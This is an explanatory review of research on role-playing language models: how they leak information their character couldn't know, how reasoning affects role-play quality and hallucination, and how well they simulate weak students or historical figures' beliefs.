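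Misreading the prompt explains little of this. For the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models correctly answered a direct question about what the character had heard and understood in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was 68.4 points in the scenes that a model read correctly, almost the same as before. For the inaudible speech, misreading does explain part of the leakage from Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, which read the flag correctly in only 34% and 54% of scenes. Sometimes a model recognised the boundary and broke it in the same reply. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentioned the parking lot.

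Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what had been said, but still about 50 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, or what to do next. In a second set of scenes, Zhang added actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read, and models leaked those as well. Four models also had to choose between two places to search. Moving the hidden object to a given place made them 49 to 63 points more likely to search there, so the secret affected what characters did as well as what they said.

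A similar gap appears in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses stories in which the reader must infer what a character can perceive, for instance that nobody can see into an opaque crisp tube. Models can often say what the character knows but still mispredict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares such models to people with certain clinical conditions, who can identify what someone believes but don't use it to predict behaviour. A role-playing model that leaks a secret may likewise have the right information about the character but not apply it when writing the character's lines.

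Larger models in the same family often leaked more. For foreign speech, net use rose from 13.9 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter one. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 in the 12-billion-parameter one, then fell to 45.7 in the 31-billion-parameter one. The smallest models may leak less partly because they understand less of the foreign speech.

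Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested leaked little or nothing. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. These models still reported speech that the character could understand about 99% of the time, so they weren't just refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, leaking 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut this to 3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71.2 points in the same condition, so size alone doesn't prevent the failure. Several of the most capable models avoid it, however, so knowing too much doesn't make it inevitable.

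### Good behaviour that depends on the format

Two of the open-weight models looked much better in the second set of scenes, which used a shorter prompt. Net use of unheard speech fell from 51 points in the first set to 0 in the second for Gemma-4-31B, and from 60 to 9 for Qwen3.8-27B. To look for the cause, Zhang started with the shorter prompt and swapped in parts of the longer one: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question.

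The part that mattered most differed by model. The layout alone was enough to bring back Gemma-4-31B's leak. It had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B compared with the character description, which raised that model's net use from 9 to 68 points. The wording of the question had the largest effect on Falcon-H1-34B and Seed-OSS-36B, bringing both to 100. The results for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B held up on 96 new scenes.

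Swapping in all four parts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Across these variants, the open-weight models still correctly reported 80% to 100% of the speech that the character could hear. The new formats therefore made the models worse at keeping secrets without impairing their ability to report speech.

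These models seem to have learned to respect the boundary only in prompts that look a certain way, rather than learning a general rule about what characters can know. Zhang suggests that the habit of crossing the boundary comes from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice, so a model trained on them is used to drawing on everything in a scene when continuing it. To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only 6 points lower than in role-play. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured what the models wrote, not how they arrived at it.

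A role-playing model's success in one test format is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another. A developer who tested Gemma-4-31B only with the shorter prompt would have concluded that it could keep a secret.

### Hiding the secret from the model

Zhang's most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character perceives. Before the model receives the scene, a program keeps the events that the character can access and replaces each of the others with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hides a glove where Mira can't see it, the prompt includes only that Alex appears to put something away. The program reduces private messages to the fact that someone sent a message, and removes speech the character can't hear.

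Across the 11 open-weight models, this filter lowered net use from 60.7 points to zero without making characters less likely to report what they did know. The secret also stopped affecting where they searched. Deleting the inaccessible events altogether stopped the leak too, but in the four models that Zhang compared, characters then mentioned the visible part of an event, such as Alex putting something away, in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the filter.

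Asking a model to do its own filtering worked less well. In one version, the model listed what the character could perceive and understand, then answered from the list, which cut net use by about 65%. The models that wrote accurate lists leaked almost nothing afterwards, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden details of foreign speech in 91% of its lists. In another version, models removed inaccessible content from the scene themselves, but often removed permitted content too. Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese remark with a statement that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

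The external filter needs an accurate record of who can perceive what. A game engine usually has one, but a novel doesn't. *Staying In Character* (2026) presents a memory system that restricts each character from a book to facts within that character's perspective. It also presents a test of 4,386 questions that a character should either answer or refuse.

Filtering the prompt can keep Alex's remark out of the scene, but it can't remove what GPT-5.5's weights already encode about Beth Harmon. A developer can instead tell the model to act as if it didn't know. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests prompts that tell a model to ignore everything after a given date. It reports that such prompts can reduce leaks of later knowledge but can't guarantee that the model forgets it.

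### Mistakes planted in the question

*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* introduces RoleKE-Bench, a set of 990 questions with planted errors about nine well-known characters. The researchers took 495 true statements and made two false versions of each. One version changes a detail that the character should be able to correct, such as the year Newton took his degree. The other introduces something the character couldn't know about, such as Newton taking his degree at Tsinghua, a Chinese university founded in 1911. For each question, a model passes if it corrects the first kind of error, or expresses doubt or refuses in response to the second. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V2, grades the responses.

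None of the 21 models did well. GPT-4o caught 44.2% of the errors about facts the character knew and 52.2% of those about things the character couldn't know. Llama 3 70B caught 32.7% and 65.0%. GPT-4o was therefore about 12 points better on the first kind of error, and Llama about 13 points better on the second. With 495 questions of each kind, the standard error of these differences is about 3 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In this pair, the model with better role knowledge was worse at respecting the limits of what the character knew. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may score higher on both kinds of error.

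Some failures on facts a character would know could come from the model's ignorance. When a user asked Llama 3 8B, playing Beethoven, whether he remembered his friend Karl Amenda teaching him the violin, the model agreed and praised Amenda's patience. Beethoven's teacher was actually a relative, Franz Rovantini. The model may not have known this, or it may have known and gone along with the user. RoleKE-Bench can't distinguish the two because it has no equivalent of CHARM's no-role control.

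The remedies that the researchers tried are more informative. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Help given to the model | Known-fact errors caught | Unknown-fact errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 25.3% |
| Passages from the character's Wikipedia article | 47.1% | 28.5% |
| Four example questions with good answers | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| Full procedure | 74.1% | 85.9% |

In the full procedure, the model receives examples, recalls related memories, uses them to search the Wikipedia article and then looks for reasons to doubt the question. The two simpler remedies each helped mainly with one kind of error. The Wikipedia passages gave GPT-3.5 facts that it lacked or had overlooked. The examples didn't overlap with the test questions, so they mostly showed how to answer. They raised the score on unknown facts by 36 points, which suggests that GPT-3.5 could already express ignorance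 but had not inferred that the role required it.

It's sometimes debatable whether a role requires the character to express confusion about things they couldn't have known. One question asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama 3 8B, playing King, replied that he was not and that his father was Martin Luther King Sr. The researchers count this as a failure because King didn't express confusion about Python. But King could deny being van Rossum's son without knowing who van Rossum was. GPT-3.5 failed more clearly when, playing Newton, it denied sharing credit for calculus with Marie Curie and then mentioned her contributions to chemistry, which the question hadn't brought up.

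### Unable to hold back, or unsure what is wanted?

Han and colleagues conclude that models know the relevant facts and fail to suppress them. The other possibility is that models could suppress them but the prompt doesn't make clear that they should.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) emphasise this ambiguity in *Concept Incongruence*. They had four models play 100 historical figures and asked about US presidents from before and after each figure's death. They expected the characters to know nothing of later presidents, but they accept that some users may want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics, and they leave open which behaviour is better. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano almost always answered the questions about later presidents, as if following the looser convention. Llama 3.1 8B professed ignorance on 18.7% of these questions but gave an answer to 93.8% of them, so it sometimes did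 both. In one reply, Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden.

The researchers then gave the models the character's year of death and told them to compare dates and decline questions about anything later. The rate of declining rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma, though the answers they did give became less accurate. This supports the ambiguity reading, but not conclusively, because the new prompt also supplied a date that the models didn't always know. Llama in character gave the correct year of death only 84% of the time, so some of its earlier failures may have come from not knowing the year.

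CHARM's prompt is ambiguous too. It tells the model to select the correct answer, and also to choose the answer the character would most likely give. In the example of Shakespeare and Beth Harmon's chess teacher, these are different options. Ambiguity would explain GPT-4o's results well, since the model mostly chose false answers in the separate runs and usually declined once the awareness question had come up in the conversation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave true answers, but they may have been following the instruction to select the correct one.

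Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for Zhang's results, because those prompts say what the character can perceive. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by an average of 32.7 points, but six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. Zhang also explicitly told three models to preserve the boundaries of the character's knowledge. Net use for foreign speech fell by about half in Gemma-4-31B (from 45.5 to 23.1 points) and Qwen3.8-27B (from 49.6 to 23.0), but didn't fall in Qwen3.5-9B (83.9 to 84.7). An unclear prompt may therefore explain about half of the problem in two of these models and none of it in the third. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 responded as intended despite any remaining ambiguity.

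Knowledge may also influence a character in ways that are harder to notice. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that stand in for survey respondents. Their personas rated obscure but real products, substances and organisations, and made-up counterparts with similar names, on a seven-point scale. Psyllium husk, a food supplement, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt said that the persona had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models whether the persona knew the real items, each model answered no to all 96 questions. Yet across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their counterparts, and household chemicals with a documented hazard scored 0.57 points lower. The models therefore appear to have used what they knew about the items as well as recognising the names.

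This setup leaves little ambiguity about what the persona knows, so it is the best evidence that models have trouble suppressing knowledge even when explicitly told to. However, the effect is small compared with that for personas described as experts, who were free to use their knowledge and rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Real names may also contain hints that the invented ones lack, and Lee and colleagues had no human respondents, so they couldn't check how people who had never heard of psyllium husk would rate it. Still, a developer can't rely on asking a persona what it knows, since these personas denied knowing the items but rated the good and bad ones differently.

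## Can a model play the role well and get the facts wrong?

Many language models can now write out their reasoning before they reply. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reasoning made some models better at playing a role but also more likely to make things up. The paper concluded that role-play and reliability trade off in current models generally. Its data support the finding about reasoning for one family of models, Qwen3, but don't support the general conclusion.

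### Twenty characters in other people's scenes

Their benchmark, FURINA-Bench, has 20 test characters, half Chinese and half English. In each language, five are well known and five are new characters written by a language model. The researchers put each character into scenes from 180 books, where it talks with the people already there. At each of the character's turns, two models draft a line. GPT-4.1 keeps the better one and picks which of five qualities that moment is best suited to test:

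- Context reliance means using what the prompt and conversation contain without contradicting it.
- Factual recall means using knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. For example, Harry Potter should correct someone who thinks he was in Hufflepuff.
- Reflective reasoning means giving believable reasons and changing one's mind when appropriate.
- Conversational ability means keeping the conversation going and noticing other people's moods.
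- Preference alignment means sounding like a person, without stock phrases or repetition.

This produced 7,181 test utterances, each with a fixed conversation leading up to it and one quality to grade. Factual recall includes knowledge of the role as well as of the real world, as the Hufflepuff example shows.

To test a model, the researchers have it and GPT-4.1 each write the character's next line. Both receive instructions on how to do well on the quality in question. GPT-4.1 then also acts as the judge, comparing the two lines twice, once in each order. The model under test earns points for each verdict:

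| Verdict on the test model's line | Points |
|---|---|
| Much better than GPT-4.1's | 3 |
| Somewhat better | 1 |
| Equal | 0.5 |
| Somewhat worse | 0 |
| Much worse | 0 |

Each item's score is the average over the two orders. A model's final score is its total divided by the maximum possible, which is three points per item.

In one item, DeepSeek-R1 plays Zero, an invented fugitive who feels no emotion, in a scene from John Green's novel *The Fault in Our Stars*. Hazel, a teenager with cancer, is crying over a letter and asks whether feelings can ever be explained. DeepSeek-R1's Zero calls them an "inefficient data stream" and an unseen burden. GPT-4.1's Zero is just as cold but asks whether she wants them explained. Judging conversational ability, the judge somewhat prefers GPT-4.1's line whichever reply it reads first, because the question gives Hazel something to answer. DeepSeek-R1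 therefore scores 0 in both orders, for an average of 0 out of 3. Two ties would have given it an average of 0.5, or 16.7%.

This scoring rewards risk-taking. A model that always ties with GPT-4.1 scores 16.7%, while one that is much better half the time and much worse the other half scores 50%. A reply ruined by an invented fact loses no more points than a slightly dull one.

### Reasoning raised both the score and the error rate

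OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest in English at 43.98%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in Chinese at 73.38%. Scores in the two languages aren't comparable, because GPT-4.1 seems to have been easier to beat in Chinese.

Wu and colleagues counted hallucinations using the explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for its verdicts. They used another model, Qwen2.5-32B, to classify whether each explanation described the reply as hallucinated, based on expressions such as "made-up" or "beyond character background". A reply counted only if this happened in both orders. They report separate rates for factual recall and context reliance, which they label as hallucinations about established and synthesized characters, but the published percentages seem to cover both kinds of character in each case.

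Qwen3 and Claude 4 Sonnet can run with reasoning off or on, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | English role-play score | English factual hallucinations | English context hallucinations | Chinese role-play score | Chinese factual hallucinations | Chinese context hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.39 → 13.96 | 6.86% → 8.53% | 2.91% → 6.30% | 45.63 → 52.36 | 5.31% → 9.95% | 6.67% → 8.24% |
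| Qwen3-32B | 14.80 → 27.27 | 6.68% → 13.73% | 5.49% → 8.72% | 63.10 → 69.05 | 3.32% → 9.02% | 5.10% → 6.97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.77 → 31.66 | 6.31% → 13.17% | 4.04% → 11.47% | 59.97 → 69.34 | 5.84% → 6.23% | 6.18% → 8.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.21 → 36.52 | 3.71% → 3.90% | 2.58% → 3.39% | 44.02 → 46.33 | 4.51% → 2.39% | 3.83% → 2.06% |

All 12 hallucination rates for Qwen3 rose. The English percentages for factual recall fit counts out of 539 replies, so Qwen3-32B went from about 36 hallucinations to 74, too large an increase to be chance. Its factual recall score also doubled, from 13.44 to 27.47. The scoring rule allows both to rise because the model can produce more lines that are much better than GPT-4.1's and also more that contain an error. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to longer thinking and more aggressive replies, which fits this pattern.

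Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, hallucinated slightly more in English with reasoning on, and about half as often in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also hallucinated more than the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 on English factual recall (7.98% versus 4.45%) but much less on Chinese (3.05% versus 8.75%).

### Famous and newly written characters

Wu and colleagues compared 12 models' scores with famous and new characters, and all 12 scored higher with the famous ones. In English, the gap ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 19.02 for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 45.46 with famous characters and 26.44 with new ones.

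Reasoning widened the gap between famous and new characters for every Qwen3 model in both languages. For Qwen3-8B in English, it raised the score for famous characters from 13.46 to 17.04 and lowered the score for new ones from 13.42 to 10.52. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models rely more on what they learned about a character in training and less on the prompt. This would also explain why the Qwen3 models contradicted their prompts more often when reasoning. But with only five characters of each kind per language, some of the gap may come from the choice of characters.

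### Does the Pareto frontier show a trade-off?

Wu and colleagues plot role-play score against reliability, which they define as 100 divided by the hallucination rate. They describe DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as strong at role-play but limited in reliability, GPT-4o as reliable but poor at role-play, and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning as having the best balance. They add that o3 does very well on both in English and to some extent goes beyond the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

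These are the results for famous characters, with reliability calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Chinese role-play score | Chinese reliability | English role-play score | English reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.16 | 32.8 | 45.46 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 76.85 | 11.1 | 32.79 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 55.66 | 41.8 | 49.94 | 53.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning | 50.65 | 41.8 | 41.95 | 25.6 |
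| GPT-4o | 26.60 | 107.5 | 25.32 | 49.0 |

In Chinese, only DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-4o are on the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 beats every Qwen3 model on both scores, and o3 matches Claude 4 Sonnet's reliability while playing the roles better. In English, o3 is the only model on the frontier because it has the highest score on both.

A frontier of three models isn't evidence of a trade-off, because we would expect about three of 12 models to be on the frontier even if the two scores were unrelated. If we rank the models by role-play, the *k*th model is on the frontier only if it is more reliable than every model ranked above it. With unrelated scores, the probability of this is 1/*k*, so the expected number on the frontier is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1.

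A better test is whether models that play roles better also hallucinate more. For famous characters, the rank correlation between role-play score and hallucination rate is about 0.27 in Chinese, as expected if there were a trade-off, but about −0.30 in English. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with 12 models it would need to reach about 0.59 in either direction. Half of the models are versions of Qwen3, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 unrelated models would.

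Calculating reliability as 100 divided by the hallucination rate doesn't change which models are on the frontier, but it exaggerates differences between models that rarely hallucinate. GPT-4o's hallucination rate of 0.93% in Chinese is consistent with 7 hallucinations in 754 replies, and four more would have cut its reliability score from 108 to 69.

The hallucination counts are also uncertain. GPT-4.1's task was to explain a preference, so it could leave out errors that didn't affect its verdict. It may also miss errors by GPT-4o and o3, which come from the same company and may get the same facts wrong. Its verdicts correlated moderately with human ones (0.63 on average over 400 samples), but that check didn't cover the hallucination counts. And a line that goes "beyond character background" may be true, like the monk's answer about the director of *Inception*.

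### When reasoning made role-play worse

Eight months before FURINA-Bench, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) reached a much less favourable view of reasoning in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*. They tested 17 models on six benchmarks, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two.

The clearest loss was on CroSS-MR, a multiple-choice test of why a character acted as they did. Scores fell for 16 of the 17 models, with Qwen2.5-72B dropping from 62.92% to 48.76%. The effect was less clear on CharacterEval, which uses a trained grader. Among GPT-4 Turbo and seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four models improved and four got worse. Feng and colleagues also found that models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly.

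They give two explanations. In attention diversion, the model has to reason and play the role at the same time, so it focuses less on the role. In linguistic style drift, the formal, orderly language of reasoning carries over into the character's speech. They base these explanations on reading 50 cases per benchmark in which Qwen2.5-7B did worse with reasoning. Because they chose only cases where it did worse, the sample illustrates how reasoning can hurt but not how often it does. Style drift also can't explain the drop on CroSS-MR, where the model only picks an option. *Thinking in Character* (2025) addresses both problems by reminding the model of its role while it reasons and adapting the style of its reasoning to the scene, and reports significantly better role-play.

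One of the six benchmarks, SocialBench, has separate multiple-choice questions on role knowledge and on how a character would behave. In English, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge score from 79.62% to 89.47% but lowered its behaviour score from 80.27% to 63.38%. Four other sizes of Qwen2.5 showed the same trade-off, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B improved on both. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge score fell from 83.13% to 46.05%, which looks more like trouble giving answers in the required form than a loss of knowledge.

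The disagreement with FURINA-Bench comes partly from what the tests reward. Reasoning can help a model write a line that a judge likes without helping it pick the correct motive in a multiple-choice question. FURINA-Bench has no multiple-choice questions, gives extra credit for outstanding lines, and tells the model how to do well on the quality being graded, so a reasoning model can plan for it. Two of the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues used measure word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises original lines.

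The kind of reasoning also differed. Most of the models Feng and colleagues tested were ordinary ones told to think step by step, whereas Qwen3's reasoning mode comes from training. But this can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 did poorly in their tests but scored near the top on FURINA-Bench.

### Reasoning in the models of 2026

Newer tests mostly find smaller effects from reasoning. *MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20-turn conversations based on novels and had GPT-5.5 grade them. Asking Qwen3-32B to reason step by step raised its average dialogue score from 48.50 to 49.85 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B gained about as much. A prompt that made the model work through the situation, the character's relevant memories and a plan for the reply raised Qwen3-32B's score to 52.03, but didn't improve on step-by-step reasoning for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B's 12-point gain on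 FURINA-Bench came from using the model's own reasoning mode and was measured on a different scale, and the bonus for outstanding lines probably accounts for some of it. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models imitated individual survey respondents, reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Reasoning also does little to stop most small open-weight models from using information their character couldn't have. When Zhang turned it on in seven of them, leakage of speech in a language the character didn't understand hardly changed (up 0.8 points on average). Leakage of speech the character hadn't heard fell by 8.5 points on average, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language its character didn't understand,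 but in its reply the character still said where the wallet was. Claude Sonnet 5.5, though, almost stopped leaking foreign speech at high reasoning effort.

Tests that don't assign the model a role suggest that longer reasoning does not by itself make models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a world whose state is known, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, with most of the increase on questions about causes.

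Training may matter more. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes evidence that hallucination can fall when developers combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and tends to rise when they use only one. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more.

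Recent models can still portray a character who seems human but make poor use of that character's past. Li and colleagues gave each model a set of the character's memories and graded how well it used them. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on anthropomorphism, or how human the character seemed (63.35 to 55.28), but much lower on using memories (48.54 to 65.89). Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both, with 63.11 and 72.95. The two skills can therefore vary separately within role-play, but the test didn't measure factual accuracy, since the memories came from novels and were in the prompt.

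### A role-play model that lost to its parent

CoSER-70B is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers fine-tuned on conversations from books. On the English part of FURINA-Bench, it scored 9.45%, compared with Llama's 12.34%, and it was lower on all five qualities. The confidence intervals are less than one point either way, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The two models hallucinated at similar rates, so the role-play training improved neither performance nor accuracy here.

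Li and colleagues found the reverse: CoSER-70B scored 51.54 and Llama 44.29. CoSER-70B was ahead on all six measures, including fidelity to the character (47.67 to 39.97). Their test resembles CoSER-70B's training, with characters in scenes from their own novels and dialogue that mixes speech, actions and thoughts. FURINA-Bench puts characters in other people's stories, limits them to one sentence at a time and adds instructions about how to reply. Fine-tuning may have made CoSER-70B better at the first kind of task and less able to adapt to the second.

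FURINA-Bench is also a poor test for comparing two weak models. Llama and CoSER-70B both scored below the 16.7% that a model would get by always tying with GPT-4.1, so Llama must have lost at least 26% of its comparisons and CoSER-70B at least 43%. Narrow and heavy losses both earn nothing, so the scores can't show which model came closer when it lost.

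## Does a model that speaks falsely in a role still represent the truth?

Some roles require a model to give wrong answers. A simulated pupil who struggles with arithmetic should make mistakes, and a simulated Darwin should say that an aether carries light. When the model gives the false answer, it may still represent the right one, or the role may have changed what it treats as true. Its answers alone can't show which has happened, but they do show how readily it replaces a correct answer with a false one when the role calls for it.

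### Telling a model to be bad at maths

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play a middle-school student who is bad at maths. The prompt listed the student's weaknesses, including careless slips and a lack of confidence, and asked for realistic mistakes. The test was 100 word problems from GSM8k, a set of school maths questions. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A good student gives the father's age as 45. In the paper's illustration, the weak student counts on their fingers, loses track and answers 44.

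The researchers also tried adding an example of a weak student's answer to the prompt, and asking the model to check its first answer against the role and revise it. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | No role | Weak student | With an example | After revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 49.7% |
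| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The paper says that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5% when they were given only the description, but its figures show this for just three of the seven. The other four lost between 12 and 29 percentage points.

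OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, never became less accurate when it played a weak student, but its written reasoning did change. GPT-4o compared each model's answers as a weak and as a strong student and rated the contrast in reasoning from 1 to 3. o1 scored 2.7, as high as Llama 3.1 70B. It often made a mistake in its working and then corrected it, perhaps because its training rewarded catching errors. Like the physician who explains *Yersinia pestis* in period English, o1 matched the role in style but gave answers that were too accurate for it.

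Claude 3.5 Sonnet could play a failing student, since its accuracy fell to 27% after it revised its answers. But when the researchers also specified the student's race, its accuracy after revising was between 88% and 91% for all three groups they tried. So a model that answers too well for its role may still be able to answer worse under a different prompt.

### Simulated pupils and real ones

Vaguer instructions have almost no effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models exam questions in medicine, English and maths, and told them to answer as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5 went from 94.6% with no role to 93.9% as a weak student, and 12 of the 21 models got slightly more answers right as a weak student. Li and colleagues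 call this the curse of knowledge and conclude that capable models can't suppress answers they already have. However, they deliberately included little in their prompts about what a weak student is like. Senthil Kumar and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions because one-sentence ones had made no difference to the output in early trials. The short prompts probably explain some of the apparent inability.

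Neither team compared the models' mistakes with those of real students in the same role. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading-test results from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. Balog and Bakken asked six models to take the same tests in the role of a typical 10- or 11-year-old, and told them that the student might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models, scored highest. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did.

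The researchers then had the model read the text and write down at most four facts, and a program removed the text before the model answered the questions. This cut the gap between the simulated and real average scores from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones, so the gap shrank because the model had fewer facts. Like Zhang's filter for speech that a character can't hear, this method withholds information instead of asking the model to ignore it.

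The simulated pupils now made about the right number of mistakes, but often on the wrong questions. The correlation between simulated and real pupils' success rates on each question was 0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports stronger correlations for maths, of up to 0.82 between simulated and real difficulty, but its simulated students did not reliably choose the same wrong answers as real ones. Most of the models that were weaker at maths simulated students better, perhaps because more of their mistakes were genuine.

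*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" a method once it has learned it. The paper therefore proposes that developers specify which concepts and misconceptions a simulated student has, so that each mistake can be traced to a particular gap. *PS²* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model on solutions that contain conceptual and procedural errors. Apart from their answers, simulated students also seem too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat to teachers, according to the review of this research in *StudentSim* (2026).

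Training can at least make a student persona more stable. Earlier work had found that students played by language models drifted towards whichever learning style was easiest to teach. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a student in conversation with a simulated teacher, rewarding each line that an LLM judge considered consistent with the student's description. The model's consistency score rose by 20.6%, and human raters also found improvements.

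This experiment didn't test whether the student could stay ignorant. The descriptions gave a school level and a learning style, such as a primary-school pupil who learns best from stories, and the prompt told students to demonstrate their knowledge. A student trained this way might still drop a misconception as soon as the teacher questioned it. The judge also wasn't fully reliable. In one published example, it marked a student's question about Greek tragedy as contradicting the persona after writing that the question fit.

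### Darwin and the aether

To find out what a model represents as true while it plays a role, Sturgeon and colleagues examined its internal activity with linear probes. As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The researchers chose the probe weights that best separated 800 true statements from 800 false ones. If the probe can also separate true and false statements it hasn't been trained on, the model's activity must contain information that correlates with truth, whatever the model outputs.

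Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers rescaled them to make 0 the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Suppose the raw averages are −2 and +2, and a statement about the aether scores −1 before training and −0.8 after it. Its rescaled score rises by 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.30, which puts it slightly closer to the average for true statements.

For Darwin, the four main kinds of test statement look like this:

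| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The most useful comparison is between the two false statements, one about the aether and one about the Sun. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, it should represent only the aether statement as closer to true. If the persona made the model less accurate in general, it should represent both that way.

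The researchers also tested how committed the model was to each claim. They gave Darwin a claim to make, such as that the aether fills all of space, and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge recorded whether Darwin stood by the claim. In a separate test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, such as whether light could cross a perfectly empty space.

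They did this for 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 statements of each kind. The researchers created each persona in four ways. Two were a system prompt and fine-tuning on in-character answers, as described earlier. The other two were:

- **Biographical facts:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name. Even with all 32, the model identified as the character only half the time.
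- **Open Character Training:** a longer process that starts from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that fit the account over its own ordinary answers, then trains on the character's descriptions of itself.

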